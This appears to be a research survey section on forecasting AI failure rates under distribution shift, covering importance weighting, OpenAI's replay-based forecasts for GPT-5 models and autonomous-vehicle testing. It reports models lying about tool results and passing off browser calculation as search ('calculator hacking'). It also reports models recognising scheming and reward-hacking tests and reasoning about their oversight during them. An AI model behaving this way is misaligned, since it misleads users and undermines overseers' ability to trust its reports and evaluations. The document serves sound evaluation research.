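*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) keeps the high-confidence guarantee in a setting where the model's own choices change which inputs it receives. The method met its target in experiments on three datasets.

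## Datasets with natural shifts and known outcomes

Datasets with labels for both the test and deployment populations let researchers check the covariate shift assumption instead of imposing it. In the tabular datasets they have examined most closely, large drops in accuracy between places come mainly from changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, which reweighting cannot correct. Reweighting works better when the population in one place drifts over a year or two. In those cases, it predicts accuracy nearly as well as the best method that needs no new labels.

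### Dividing a drop in accuracy into three parts

Suppose a model's failure rate rises from R_P in the test to R_Q in deployment. With graded outcomes from both sides, a researcher can compare r_P(x) and r_Q(x), the chances of failure on the same input, but only for inputs that occur in both populations. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution S, which favors inputs that are common in both:

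s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

Nobody can draw inputs from S, but reweighting approximates it. Each test result gets a weight proportional to w/(1 + w) and each deployment result a weight proportional to 1/(1 + w), where w is the usual importance weight from a classifier. Both expressions stay between 0 and 1 however large w is, so the method tolerates uneven importance weights better than the ordinary weighted estimate does. The rise in the failure rate then splits exactly:

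R_Q − R_P = (E_S[r_P] − R_P) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (R_Q − E_S[r_Q]).

- **Harder familiar inputs**, E_S[r_P] − R_P. Inputs that the model already found difficult in the test have become more common.
- **Changed link**, E_S[r_Q − r_P]. The model fails more often on the same inputs.
- **Rare or unseen inputs**, R_Q − E_S[r_Q]. The model does badly on inputs that the test seldom or never contained.

If the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed, importance weighting fully accounts for the harder familiar inputs. It also accounts for the rare inputs if the test set contains some. The table gives the three parts in percentage points of accuracy for five cases from the paper.

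| Shift | Harder familiar inputs | Changed link | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, only people up to 25 to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, too many people up to 25 to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, features trained to hide the shift | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

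In the first row, a model predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It is right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The three parts of the drop add up to 8.4 points, and the changed link accounts for three quarters of that. Cai and colleagues produced this change by withholding education from the model. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so two people with identical records have different chances of having a job in the two states. If the link changed by about as much for all Marylanders as it did on the shared distribution, weighting would account for only 2.1 of the 8.4 points and give a forecast failure rate of about 32%, when the real rate was about 39%. A new model that used education was right for 70% of people in Maryland.

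Reweighting test results could help with only one of the two age shifts. If the test includes nobody over 25, the support condition fails because there are no results from that group to reweight. If it includes some older people but too few, weighting could in principle account for all but 0.27 points. For the second shift, Cai and colleagues reweighted the *training* data, and the model's accuracy on the general population rose from 69% to 80%.

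The researchers trained a land-use classifier on satellite images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onward. With ordinary training, nearly all of the drop in performance came from the change in inputs, so the covariate shift assumption held quite well for the features the network learned. A second network learned features that made the old and new images hard to tell apart. This removed most of the input shift but changed the relationship between features and labels, and the network did no better on the new images. A tester who computed weights from those features would have seen little shift and predicted little of the drop. Johansson and colleagues described this danger in theory.

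A weighted estimate can still be inaccurate when the changed-link part is small. The error left after weighting is E_Q[r_Q − r_P], an average over deployment, whereas the changed-link part averages the same difference over the shared distribution. In the earlier case, agentic prompts fail 3% of the time in deployment instead of 2%, so the true failure rate is 0.8% and the weighted estimate is 0.2 points too low. The decomposition divides the total rise of 0.59 points into 0.07 for harder familiar inputs, 0.04 for the changed link and 0.48 for rare inputs. Agentic prompts make up 20% of deployment but only 4% of the shared distribution, so most of the changed link's effect is counted in the part for rare inputs.

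### How often the link changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this decomposition to five datasets of US census and traffic records in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They examined 169 pairs of populations, mostly different states or cities, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. A change in the link between inputs and outcomes was the main cause in most pairs, a share the paper gives as 80% in its introduction and 87.2% in its results.

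The table shows seven pairs chosen to cover a range of shifts. The last column is the drop multiplied by the share due to the changed link, a rough estimate of what weighting would miss.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed link | Points due to changed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 |
| Moved home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 |
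| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 |
| Public health insurance, New York in 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 |
| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0 |

The researchers built the last shift themselves because they had found few natural shifts that came mainly from the inputs, except for changes over time within one state. They also found that, in the datasets from earlier work, models transfer fairly well between demographic groups, such as from white men to non-white women. So the covariate shift assumption seems safer when the mix of people changes within one place than when a model moves to a new place.

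The 169 pairs are not a random sample of deployments. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose pairs with large drops, and changed links may be more common among those than among pairs with small drops. The data also cover only economics and transport. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision by Wang, Liu and colleagues, extends the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and changed links are still the most common kind of shift.

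A likely reason is that tables leave out relevant information. A census record has about ten to twenty entries, which omit much of what determines a person's income. Liu, Wang and colleagues think that the link between input and right answer changes less often for images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to answer correctly. The satellite result fits this, as does DomainNet, where an image's style is visible in the image itself. For a language model, it matters whether x includes the model's whole input, because the prompt alone may be identical in the test and in deployment while the files, tools or earlier messages differ.

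Researchers can sometimes find the missing variable. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, the link had changed most for college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. The researchers suspected language, since those jobs involve a lot of communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey, the drop shrank from about 10 points to about 2. Adding it made no real difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota, so the variables a model needs may depend on where it is deployed.

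Social scientists have run a similar test on experiments repeated at many sites. If only the mix of participants differs, reweighting one site's participants to match another's should reproduce the other site's result. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler's *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) checked this with 680 studies across 65 sites. Confidence intervals that assumed covariate shift contained the other site's result too rarely, and reweighting didn't reliably bring the estimates closer together.

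These are effects of treatments on people, not failure rates of a model, and the sites recorded only a few characteristics of each participant. Still, the result is a reason not to trust an interval after weighting on only a few demographic variables. Jin and colleagues also report that the size of the measured shift helps to predict the size of the unmeasured one. A tester could therefore widen the margin when the inputs have changed a lot, even if the weights account for that change.

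### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Hospitals often adopt a prediction model based on its accuracy on other hospitals' patients. Cai and colleagues mention a sepsis model that is sold by Epic, a medical-records software company, and used by hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%, where guessing would give 50%. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising an alert for 18% of all patients.

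Weighting probably would not have predicted this. Michigan could have compared its patient mix with the vendor's only if the vendor had shared individual records and results. A different mix is also only one possible cause. Hospitals differ in when they order tests and in how they define and record sepsis, and the same score for the same patient can be a success under one definition and a failure under another. Unlabeled patient records would not reveal this kind of change in the link between patient data and outcomes.

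### Weighting compared with other estimates that need no labels

Several methods estimate accuracy in deployment from the model's own confidence instead of, or as well as, importance weights.

*Average confidence* treats the confidence scores as probabilities. If the model is on average 97% confident on deployment inputs, the estimated failure rate is 3%. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time. Scores that are calibrated on the test data are often no longer calibrated after a shift.

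*Learned thresholds* come from Garg and colleagues' *Leveraging unlabeled data to predict out-of-distribution performance* (2022). The tester chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of test inputs below it equals the test failure rate. The share of deployment inputs below the same threshold is the estimated deployment failure rate. In the running example, the threshold would be the 21st lowest confidence among the 10,000 test prompts. The method matches only the number of failures, so those 21 prompts need not include any actual failures. Garg and colleagues reported errors two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods, mostly on images. They also proved that no such method can work without assumptions about the shift.

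*Adapted calibration* combines confidence with weighting. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, propose a method called PAPE, which has three steps:

1. Estimate importance weights with a classifier.
2. Use the weighted test results to fit a function that turns the model's confidence into the probability of each outcome in deployment.
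3. Apply the function to the deployment inputs and average the resulting chances of failure.

This amounts to the prediction half of the doubly robust estimate, with the confidence score as the only feature.

Białek and colleagues compared these methods on census data from all 50 states, with five prediction tasks and five kinds of model. They trained each model on data from 2015, used 2016 as the labeled test set, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. After they removed small datasets and useless models, 959 combinations and 36,557 batches remained. They also compared the methods on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). The shifts in these datasets are more varied, and the covariate shift assumption may not hold. The datasets include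 data on diabetes, hypertension and hospital readmission, but Białek and colleagues report only the combined results.

The table gives errors in estimated accuracy. One unit is the standard error of accuracy in a random batch of 2,000, or about 0.9 percentage points for a model that fails 20% of the time.

| Method | Census, average error | Census, root-mean-square error | TableShift, average error | TableShift, root-mean-square error |
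|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift ignored | 1.62 | 2.88 | 2.11 | 2.92 |
| Learned threshold | 1.58 | 2.79 | 1.94 | 3.20 |
| Change in average confidence | 1.13 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 2.54 |
| Average calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 2.06 |
| Adapted calibration (PAPE) | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

Even a perfect forecast would score about 0.8, according to Białek and colleagues, because the accuracy measured in each batch varies by chance. On the census data, importance weighting is only about 0.24 above this best possible score, compared with 0.82 for ignoring the shift. Importance weighting's advantage over calibrated confidence is clearest in the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses.

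However, these census comparisons stay within one state and span only a year or two. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that shifts of this kind are mostly changes in the inputs. On TableShift, the best method's error is almost twice the level expected from chance, and PAPE improves on plain weighting by only 0.07. A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes in some of those datasets would explain this, because it would bias both methods' estimates.

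Three of the four researchers behind PAPE work for NannyML, which sells monitoring software, so an independent comparison would be welcome. Their finding that plain weighting comes second is easier to trust because they weren't proposing that method. They left out Mandoline, the slice-based method, because it needs a person to say what has changed.

PAPE gets part of its advantage by replacing right-or-wrong outcomes with probabilities, which vary less from one input to the next. On Californian employment data, small batches hurt weighting the most. PAPE's advantage may not carry over to rare failures. With 21 failures in the test, the function that converts confidence into a chance of failure would depend on those 21. The researchers' comparison of variances assumes that this function is exact.

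### Which methods come with a guarantee

Learned thresholds give no upper bound on the failure rate. Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE's error for a measure like accuracy is at most the calibration error that remains in deployment, but measuring that calibration error requires deployment labels. Importance weighting has the guarantees from the earlier sections if the weights are known or have valid ranges. The version in these comparisons took its weights directly from a classifier, so those guarantees don't apply to it.

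Rosenfeld and Garg took another approach in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023). Their bound doesn't use weights at all. It uses a second classifier, the critic, and assumes that each input has one correct answer in both populations:

1. Let D be the rate at which the critic disagrees with the model on deployment inputs, minus the same rate on test inputs.
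2. If the critic always gave the correct answer, every disagreement would be a failure of the model, and D would equal R_Q − R_P exactly.
3. The tester trains the critic to agree with the model on test inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs, so that D is as large as possible.
4. If this D is at least as large as the one for the correct answers, then R_Q ≤ R_P + D.

The "almost" in the title refers to the condition in the last step. The condition seems plausible, because the critic is chosen to make D large and the correct answers are not, but checking it requires deployment labels. In experiments on image datasets, the bound was nearly always valid. Its average error was similar to that of the estimates without a guarantee, which were often too optimistic.

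The bound isn't much use when failures are rare. With n test inputs and m separate deployment inputs, sampling error adds a margin of

√((n + 4m) ln(1/δ)/(2nm)).

With 10,000 test prompts and 500 deployment prompts, this is 6.0 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even with unlimited deployment prompts, it would be 2.4 points, four times the failure rate in the running example.

### Checking a forecast with a few labels

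Grading a small sample from deployment tests the forecast directly, whatever the cause of the error. Even a few hundred labels can be very useful when failures are common. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that labeled data from the new population helped them choose better models. They also found that adding 250 training examples from the group where the link between inputs and outcomes had changed most improved accuracy in that group more than adding 250 random examples.

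Rare failures need far more labels. Suppose the forecast is 0.6% and the tester wants to know whether the true rate is twice that. With 300 random labels, the forecast implies 1.8 failures and a doubled rate implies 3.6. To keep false alarms below 5%, the tester would have to wait for at least five failures, and this would catch a doubling only 29% of the time. With 1,500 labels, the expected numbers are 9 and 18. An alarm at 15 failures has a false-alarm rate of about 4% and catches a doubling about 80% of the time. For these error rates, the general rule is

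labels needed ≈ 9/(forecast failure rate).

A forecast of 0.1% needs about 9,000 labels, and a forecast of 0.01% about 90,000.

The rule treats the forecast as exact. In the running example, the forecast has a standard error of 0.2 points, and a rough calculation that includes this error raises the requirement from 1,500 labels to more than 5,000. With that many deployment labels, the failure rate can be estimated directly and the forecast is hardly needed. Even 1,500 random deployment labels, if nine are failures, give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 1.05%. That is lower than the 1.2% from rejection sampling with all 10,000 test prompts and known weights, and it doesn't rely on the covariate shift assumption.

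Splitting the failure rate into its three parts still leaves small changes hard to detect. In the move from West Virginia to Maryland, the changed-link part had a standard error of about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect a change of 6 points but not one of 0.6.

A tester can use fewer labels by grading only the kind of input that matters most. Suppose the failure rate on agentic prompts doubles from 2% to 4% and nothing else changes, so the overall rate rises from 0.6% to 1.0%. Detecting this rise takes about 3,000 random labels. If the tester sorts the deployment prompts by type first and grades only the agentic ones, about 450 labels are enough, though finding them means sorting about 2,250 prompts. This also directly tests the covariate shift assumption at the level of prompt type. However, the 2% comes from only four failures in 200 test prompts, so a mismatch could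 mean that the test figure was wrong by chance. Even then, the 450 new labels give the better estimate of how often agentic prompts fail in deployment.

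## Forecasts checked against systems in use

Researchers have forecast failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 models from old conversations and compared them with the rates measured after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rates, without any weighting. The largest errors arose because the test didn't reproduce the conditions of real use, and weighting can't correct for that. Testers of self-driving cars use weights, which they can calculate exactly because they design the test traffic.

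### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has four steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Grade only that response, using another language model with a fixed prompt for each kind of failure.
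4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Here, P is the old model's traffic and Q is the new model's. Without weights, the forecast only estimates R_P, so the results show how much error weighting would need to correct.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out enterprise customers, software that calls the model directly, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. Both the forecasts and the later measurements exclude these cases, so a good match between them doesn't show that the method works there.

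The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the results of a tool. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The results below use the later forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

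### How close the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

The published failure rates for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the rates for GPT-5.2, the previous model. Failures that are common in one model tend to be common in the next, so on this measure, a developer who skipped the replay and reused the old rates would have done about as well.

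The table shows eight of the 20 failures, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Saying it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
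| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

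Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two, four were off by a factor of between two and four, and the forecast for calculator hacking was off by more than a factor of four. The last five were all too low.

An upper bound for sampling error would not have helped much with calculator hacking. The study had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 to replay. At a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a sample of that size would contain about three failures. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound would then be about 4 per 100,000, far below the actual rate of 35 per 100,000.

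The researchers had predicted that their forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next. The registered test did not support this (p = 0.66), and the replay was closer than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 failures. Among the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer for 8. Developers most want to predict these larger changes, but nobody knows before release which failures will change that much.

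Among disallowed-content failures that changed by at least that factor, the replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, predicted it in 7 of the 13.

OpenAI studied its own models, using private data that outsiders can't check. In the study's favor, the researchers registered their hypotheses and reported the one that failed. They also corrected a copying error in their registered figures, though the error had favored their method.

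### Changed conversations and an unrealistic replay

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. This lets them split each error in two:

- **Changed conversations.** The difference between replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own. The model and the replay software are the same in both cases.
- **Unrealistic replay.** The difference between replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and its real failure rate. The mix of conversations is the same in both cases.

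The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the replay. If the replay had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the problem was the software that generated the responses, which differed from the version in ChatGPT. They have since replaced it. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or file read may return a different result when the model repeats it later.

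Weighting corrects only for changes in the conversations. An unrealistic replay changes the chance of failure on the same input, so it breaks the covariate shift assumption. Even if weighting had raised the calculator-hacking forecast by the full factor of 2.5, the forecast would have been only about 4 per 100,000.

Weighting could also make some forecasts worse, because the two errors can cancel. Suppose the replay halves the failure rate, while the old conversations contain twice as many of the prompts that cause the failure. The forecast is then correct by luck, and correcting only the mix of conversations would make it too low by a factor of two.

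Before release, the weights would also have to come from recent traffic to the old model. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. They think this suggests that newer conversations would give better forecasts, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which could explain some of the variation.

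A more realistic replay is possible even for agents that use many tools. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be risky, so a second language model simulated the tools' responses. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

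A judge based on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real run from a pair in which the other was simulated. The judge mistook simulated runs made without this extra information for real ones 11.6% of the time. For runs made with all of it, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The failure rates in simulated runs of GPT-5.4 were also similar to its real ones. These results are good evidence that the imitation tools were realistic, but they aren't a forecast for a new model, and a more capable judge might find differences.

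### Public conversations as a substitute

Because researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its traffic, Sheahan and Carroll tried the same replay with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, using five OpenAI models. Ninety-five percent of their predictions were within a factor of 11 of the rate in deployment, and the correlation was 0.65. For the three models that both studies forecast, Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic.

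Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors for the six kinds of agentic failure, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure is hard to interpret because they also give an average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two numbers must use different measures. Raw ratios can become very large when a sample contains almost no failures of some kind, and a few such cases may account for much of the 37.

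Both studies took random samples of WildChat. Weighting the conversations to match current traffic might improve the predictions, but nobody seems to have tried it. It should correct for simple differences in the mix of conversations, such as length. Many WildChat conversations are very short, and 3% of the sample consisted only of a greeting. If 30% of current conversations had two user turns or fewer, compared with 67% in WildChat, the weights would be 0.45 for short conversations and 2.1 for longer ones. The effective sample size would be about 62,000, which is still plenty. OpenAI could make this possible by publishing the share of each type of conversation, without releasing any text.

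Recent ChatGPT traffic already has nearly the right mix, and its average error was still 1.75, so perfect weights would probably reduce WildChat's error to about that level but not much further.

Agentic tasks would remain a problem. WildChat's users chatted with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a free website, and hardly any of them could have been giving an agent a long task. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 conversations resemble current agentic work, which makes up 5% of traffic. Each would have a weight of 500. A single failure among them would add 500 per 100,000 to the estimate, which is more than the total rate of any failure in the GPT-5.4 study. If none of the 10 contained a failure, they would add nothing. For tasks that WildChat lacks entirely, the support condition fails because there are no conversations to reweight.

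Replaying old prompts still reveals some failures with tools, because the model answers them with current tools. An old arithmetic question can therefore trigger a new failure. GPT-5.1, for example, engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use.

Weighting also can't correct for differences that the tester doesn't observe. WildChat users had agreed to the release of their conversations, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects or approached them differently.

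### Tests that a model can recognise

Models can easily tell traditional safety tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of runs from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

The traditional tests barely overlap with real use. Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against its instructions. GPT-5.2 labeled all but one of about 10,000 runs from these tests as evaluations, while about 95% of real conversations did not get that label. If a developer weighted these tests to match real traffic, that one run would have to represent about 95% of deployment, and the effective sample size would be about one.

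Even allowing for sampling error in that single run, the maximum weight would be at least 2,000, so the 3B/n formula would give an upper bound of at least 60% after 10,000 runs without a failure.

These figures are approximate because GPT-5.2 saw its own responses as well as the inputs, whereas the weights depend only on the inputs. Its reasoning suggests it relied mainly on format, such as exam-style questions. If format had no effect on failure, the tester could leave it out of the weights, and the overlap might be much better.

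A test's format may well affect failure rates, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% of scheming tests, 76% of reward-hacking tests and 0.12% of real conversations. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Another model read this reasoning and rated its effect on GPT-5.2's decisions from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. Researchers at OpenAI also report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The ratings are one model's reading of another's reasoning, so removing the cues that reveal a test and measuring the change in failures would give stronger evidence.

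This makes weighting difficult, because including format in the description of an input leaves hardly any overlap between test and deployment inputs, while leaving it out violates the covariate shift assumption.

If the model in the running example recognised the agentic prompts as tests and failed on only one of the 200 instead of four, the weighted estimate would drop from 0.6% to 0.3%, but the deployment failure rate would stay the same.

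Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem. But the similar figures of 5.4% and 5.1% don't prove that a model can't tell a replay from real use, because GPT-5.2 was looking for evaluations in general. Training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of conversation would test this more directly.

### Driving tests with known weights

A replay of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, which would mean using importance weights. Researchers who test self-driving cars already do this, because American drivers crash only about twice per million miles and a representative test would take too long.

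In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations for the car under test. The starting point is a model of ordinary traffic, built from recordings of real driving. It gives the probability of each maneuver in each situation. The weight of a test run is the product, over all time steps, of

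(probability of the other vehicles' maneuvers in ordinary traffic)/(their probability in the test).

The researchers set both probabilities, so they know the weights exactly. If another vehicle cuts in with probability 1 in 10,000 in ordinary traffic and 1 in 10 in the test, a run with a cut-in gets a weight of 0.001 and a run without one gets about 1.1.

The dangerous runs in the driving test therefore have the *smallest* weights, and the estimate is a sum of many crashes that each add very little. In the running example, by contrast, the agentic prompts that fail most have the largest weights, so four failures dominate the estimate.

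In a simulation of a 400-meter stretch of highway, the car crashed about once in 310 test runs, compared with once in 6.3 million runs of ordinary traffic. Weighting counted each test crash as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash on average, and the two crash rates then agreed. The weighted test needed about 91,000 runs to reach the same precision as 190 million ordinary ones. However, the ordinary simulation produced only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could have missed a difference of about 25% between the two rates.

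The method works partly because it lets only one vehicle at a time depart from ordinary behavior, and only at critical moments. Weights multiply across vehicles and time steps, just as they do across independent features, so more changes could easily make them extremely uneven. When Feng and colleagues trained the vehicles a different way, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate even with the correct weights.

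This result shows that weighting recovers the crash rate in the simulated traffic. Whether it also recovers the rate on real roads depends on the traffic model. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked their model against Michigan crash records. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real ones 3.00 times. Their weighted test then estimated that Autoware, an open-source driving system, would crash about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also drove real cars on a closed track, but only to show that such tests are feasible, so they had no observed crash rate to compare with the Autoware forecast.

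A traffic model that reproduces human crashes could still be wrong about how people react to a car that doesn't drive like a human. It also has to get the frequency of rare maneuvers right. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared two models of how drivers vary. The one based on a normal distribution produced significantly too few crashes, while the one with a heavier tail matched the real rate. If a traffic model makes a dangerous maneuver ten times too rare, every crash that follows from it gets a weight ten times too small, even if the weights are exact for the model.

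Angell, Singhal and colleagues use a similar method for language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They sample answers from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, then use importance sampling to estimate the original model's rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The importance weights apply to the outputs for a fixed input, so they don't correct for a different mix of inputs. A tester could combine this method with reweighting for covariate shift by estimating the chance of failure on each of many real prompts, then averaging over the deployment mix.

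### Inputs that change because of the model

The mix of prompts changes quickly even without a new model. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English-language prompts in WildChat using MAUVE, a similarity score that is close to 1 when two collections have nearly the same mix. Random samples scored 0.96. Prompts from different periods between April 2023 and May 2024 scored 0.54 on average, those from different groups of users 0.61, and those from different places 0.05. Similarity fell as the gap in time grew, and later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions. Weights based on last year's traffic could therefore be badly out of date.

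The study also reports an average "loss" of 73%, which is the share of comparisons lost by models trained on mismatched prompts, not a failure rate. Seegmiller and Preum trained pairs of small models, one on prompts from the same population as the test prompts and one on prompts from other user groups, other places or an earlier time. GPT-4o chose the better response. The mismatched model lost 44% of the comparisons across time and won 37%, but it lost about 88% across user groups and across places. These results show how much the choice of training data matters, but a deployment forecast needs to know how the failure rate of one finished model changes with its inputs. The replay of GPT-5.4 is better evidence of that. In that replay, the change in conversations between two models made a difference of at most a factor of 2.5.

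Releasing a new model can change the inputs. OpenAI calls this a major concern for its method, especially if users adapt to what the new model can do. In the running example, suppose a new model fails on 1.5% of agentic tasks instead of 2%. Using the old mix of prompts, the method forecasts that the overall failure rate will fall from 0.6% to 0.5%. But users notice the improvement, and agentic prompts rise from 20% to 40% of the total while chat falls from 50% to 30%. The overall rate then rises to 0.78%, even though the new model is at least as reliable as the old one on every type of prompt.

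The same thing happens within a single conversation, because each message from the user depends partly on the model's last answer. A replayed conversation contains the old model's answers and stops after one new response. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but they tested ordinary chats, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

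Driving simulators handle this better because the simulated traffic reacts to the car under test, so a car that brakes too hard can cause a crash behind it. The weights remain exact because each step compares the probabilities of the other vehicles' maneuvers in the situation the car has helped create. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) includes such effects in its definition of safe behavior, along with a car's tendency to get into dangerous situations. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a simulated user, and testers would have to compare the simulated user's behavior with that of real users as carefully as the Michigan team checked its simulated traffic.

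New abilities also bring inputs that no old conversation contains. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. The company first released it to a limited group of its own staff, and it failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and safeguards. Reweighting the old test results could not have predicted those failures if the old tests contained no tasks of that kind.
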